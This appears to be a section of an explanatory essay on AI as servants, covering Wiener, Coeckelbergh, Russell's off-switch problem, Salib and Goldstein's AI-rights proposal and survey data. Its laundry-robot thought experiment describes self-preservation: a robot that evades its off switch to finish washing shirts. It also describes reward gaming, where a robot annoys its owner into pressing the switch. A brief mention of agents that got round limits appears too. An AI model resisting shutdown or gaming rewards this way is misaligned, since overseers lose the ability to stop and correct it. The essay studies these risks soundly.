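Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, doubted that people could have perfect servants. He wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he compared machines to the philosopher slaves of ancient Greece, who could outwit their masters.

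Petersen could reply that a clever servant that wants what its master wants has no need to outwit anyone. But Wiener also points out how hard it is to specify what people want. The purpose they put into a machine may be only "a colorful imitation" of the one they had in mind. An owner who asks for clean clothes as quickly as possible might get them back shrunk. A more intelligent machine would pursue the wrong purpose more effectively. Wiener also warns that people might not understand how a machine had done its task until long after it had finished, when it would be too late to object.

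The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh is more concerned about the owners. He uses Hegel's account of master and slave, which Kinyon applied to Radius. In that account, the slave learns skills by working on things, while the master only enjoys the results. In time, the master can't manage without someone he considers his inferior.

Coeckelbergh, in *The tragedy of the master* (2015), argues that people who remain masters of their machines become vulnerable and cut off from the world the machines handle for them. He considers this a greater danger of automation than machines enslaving people. For example, if a hospital let robots dispense all its medicines until nobody on the staff remembered how, a software fault could harm patients even though no robot had disobeyed. Coeckelbergh also questions whether people should think about technology in terms of masters and slaves at all.

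Human dependence on machines makes their resistance much harder to defeat, though it doesn't give them a motive to revolt. A laundry robot on strike would inconvenience a household that had forgotten how to wash clothes, but a city that relied on robots for food, water and medicine would be in serious trouble if they stopped working.

### Resistance without resentment

A machine doesn't need feelings to resist people. Suppose another laundry robot feels nothing, and its program chooses whichever action will lead to the most clean shirts. It has washed 10 of the 40 shirts in the basket when its owner reaches for the off switch. The total will be 10 if the robot lets her press the switch and 40 if it rolls out of reach, so the program moves the robot away.

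This robot avoids the switch because being off would stop it from washing shirts, not because it hates its owner or values its life. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew after it concludes that their plan to shut it down would endanger the mission.

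Most machines don't resist being switched off. A washing machine can't predict that someone is about to unplug it, or prevent it. The danger arises when a system can foresee an interruption, can prevent it, and has a goal that gives it no reason to accept being stopped. The software agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 showed that software can get round limits to reach a goal, but not that it will resist being switched off.

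Designers could reward the robot for letting people switch it off, but the size of the reward matters. If the robot gets one point per shirt and 50 points when someone presses the switch, it will score higher by annoying its owner until she presses it than by washing all 40 shirts. Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want. Such a robot could treat the owner's hand on the switch as evidence that it was making a mistake, and so have a reason to let her stop it. This works only if the robot remains uncertain and believes that its owner knows something it doesn't.

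Better treatment helps if mistreatment is the reason for resistance, but this robot would resist even if nobody had ever mistreated it. The owner could thank it, give it a name and never kick it, and 40 shirts would still be more than 10. Giving it a day off would only reduce the number of shirts.

People could also mistreat a robot that has a reliable off switch, just as a prison with perfect locks can hold innocent people. The table compares five versions of the laundry robot.

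| Laundry robot | Could people wrong it? | Would it have a motive to resist? |
|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing and always stops on command | No | No |
| Feels nothing and maximises clean shirts | No | Yes, if someone tries to stop it early |
| Feels, and hates the work | Yes | Yes |
| Feels, loves the work and accepts the switch | Philosophers disagree | No |
| Feels, loves the work and can't bear to leave it unfinished | Philosophers disagree | Yes, if someone tries to stop it early |

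The last robot shows why making servants happy isn't enough to make them safe. It would resist its owner because it loves its work, and that love was supposed to make it a good servant.

### Could legal rights prevent a conflict?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving some AI systems legal rights in order to keep people safe, rather than for the systems' own welfare. They mean future systems, with or without robot bodies, that can make long-term plans and whose goals conflict with people's.

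Salib and Goldstein argue that if artificial workers had no legal rights, they and humans would be in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by attacking even though both would be better off at peace. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other attacks (1 rather than 0) or not (5 rather than 3).

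They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. Both sides could then gain from many small trades. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 7, each side would do better by keeping the peace than by attacking a peaceful partner, which would still bring only 5. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety, because a system whose goals conflict with people's would still have little to lose by fighting.

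This could help with both resentful workers and unfeeling machines that pursue goals, since either might gain more by trading. It would also let a worker like the laundry robot leave a bad owner without fighting. But even with these numbers, each side would still do better to attack if it expected the other to attack first. The rights would therefore have to be credible, and people who could cancel them at any time might struggle to convince anyone that they wouldn't.

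The proposal also depends on people having something to offer. A system that could do every job better and more cheaply might gain little from trade and more from taking what it wanted. In the meantime, owning property could make it more dangerous, because it could use its earnings to buy computers or hire people. A system whose only goal was to wash shirts might spend all its earnings on washing machines.

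Bryson's worry about responsibility applies here too. If a robot could own property and appear in court, its manufacturer might try to shift the blame and the financial liability onto it. If the robot felt nothing, people might also give up some of their own interests for something that had no interests. Salib and Goldstein could answer that companies have no feelings either, but the law lets them own property because this is useful to people.

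### What the public thinks robots deserve

Many Americans would give a sentient machine some moral consideration. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of American adults that the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, ran in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for it. Moral concern for AI and the feeling that AI was a threat had both risen since 2021.

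The questions about respect and rights concerned machines that can feel, so the answers don't show how many people think existing robots suffer. The answers may also have changed since 2023, as far more people now talk to chatbots. Still, the respondents' median forecast was that sentient AI would exist within five years.

Most respondents supported bans on sentient AI (69%) and on AI smarter than humans (63%). A ban on sentient AI would be close to what Bryson recommends, and it would prevent the kind of revolt that Čapek imagined, in which workers rebel because they have begun to mind how they are treated. It would still allow a robot that feels nothing but moves away to avoid being switched off.
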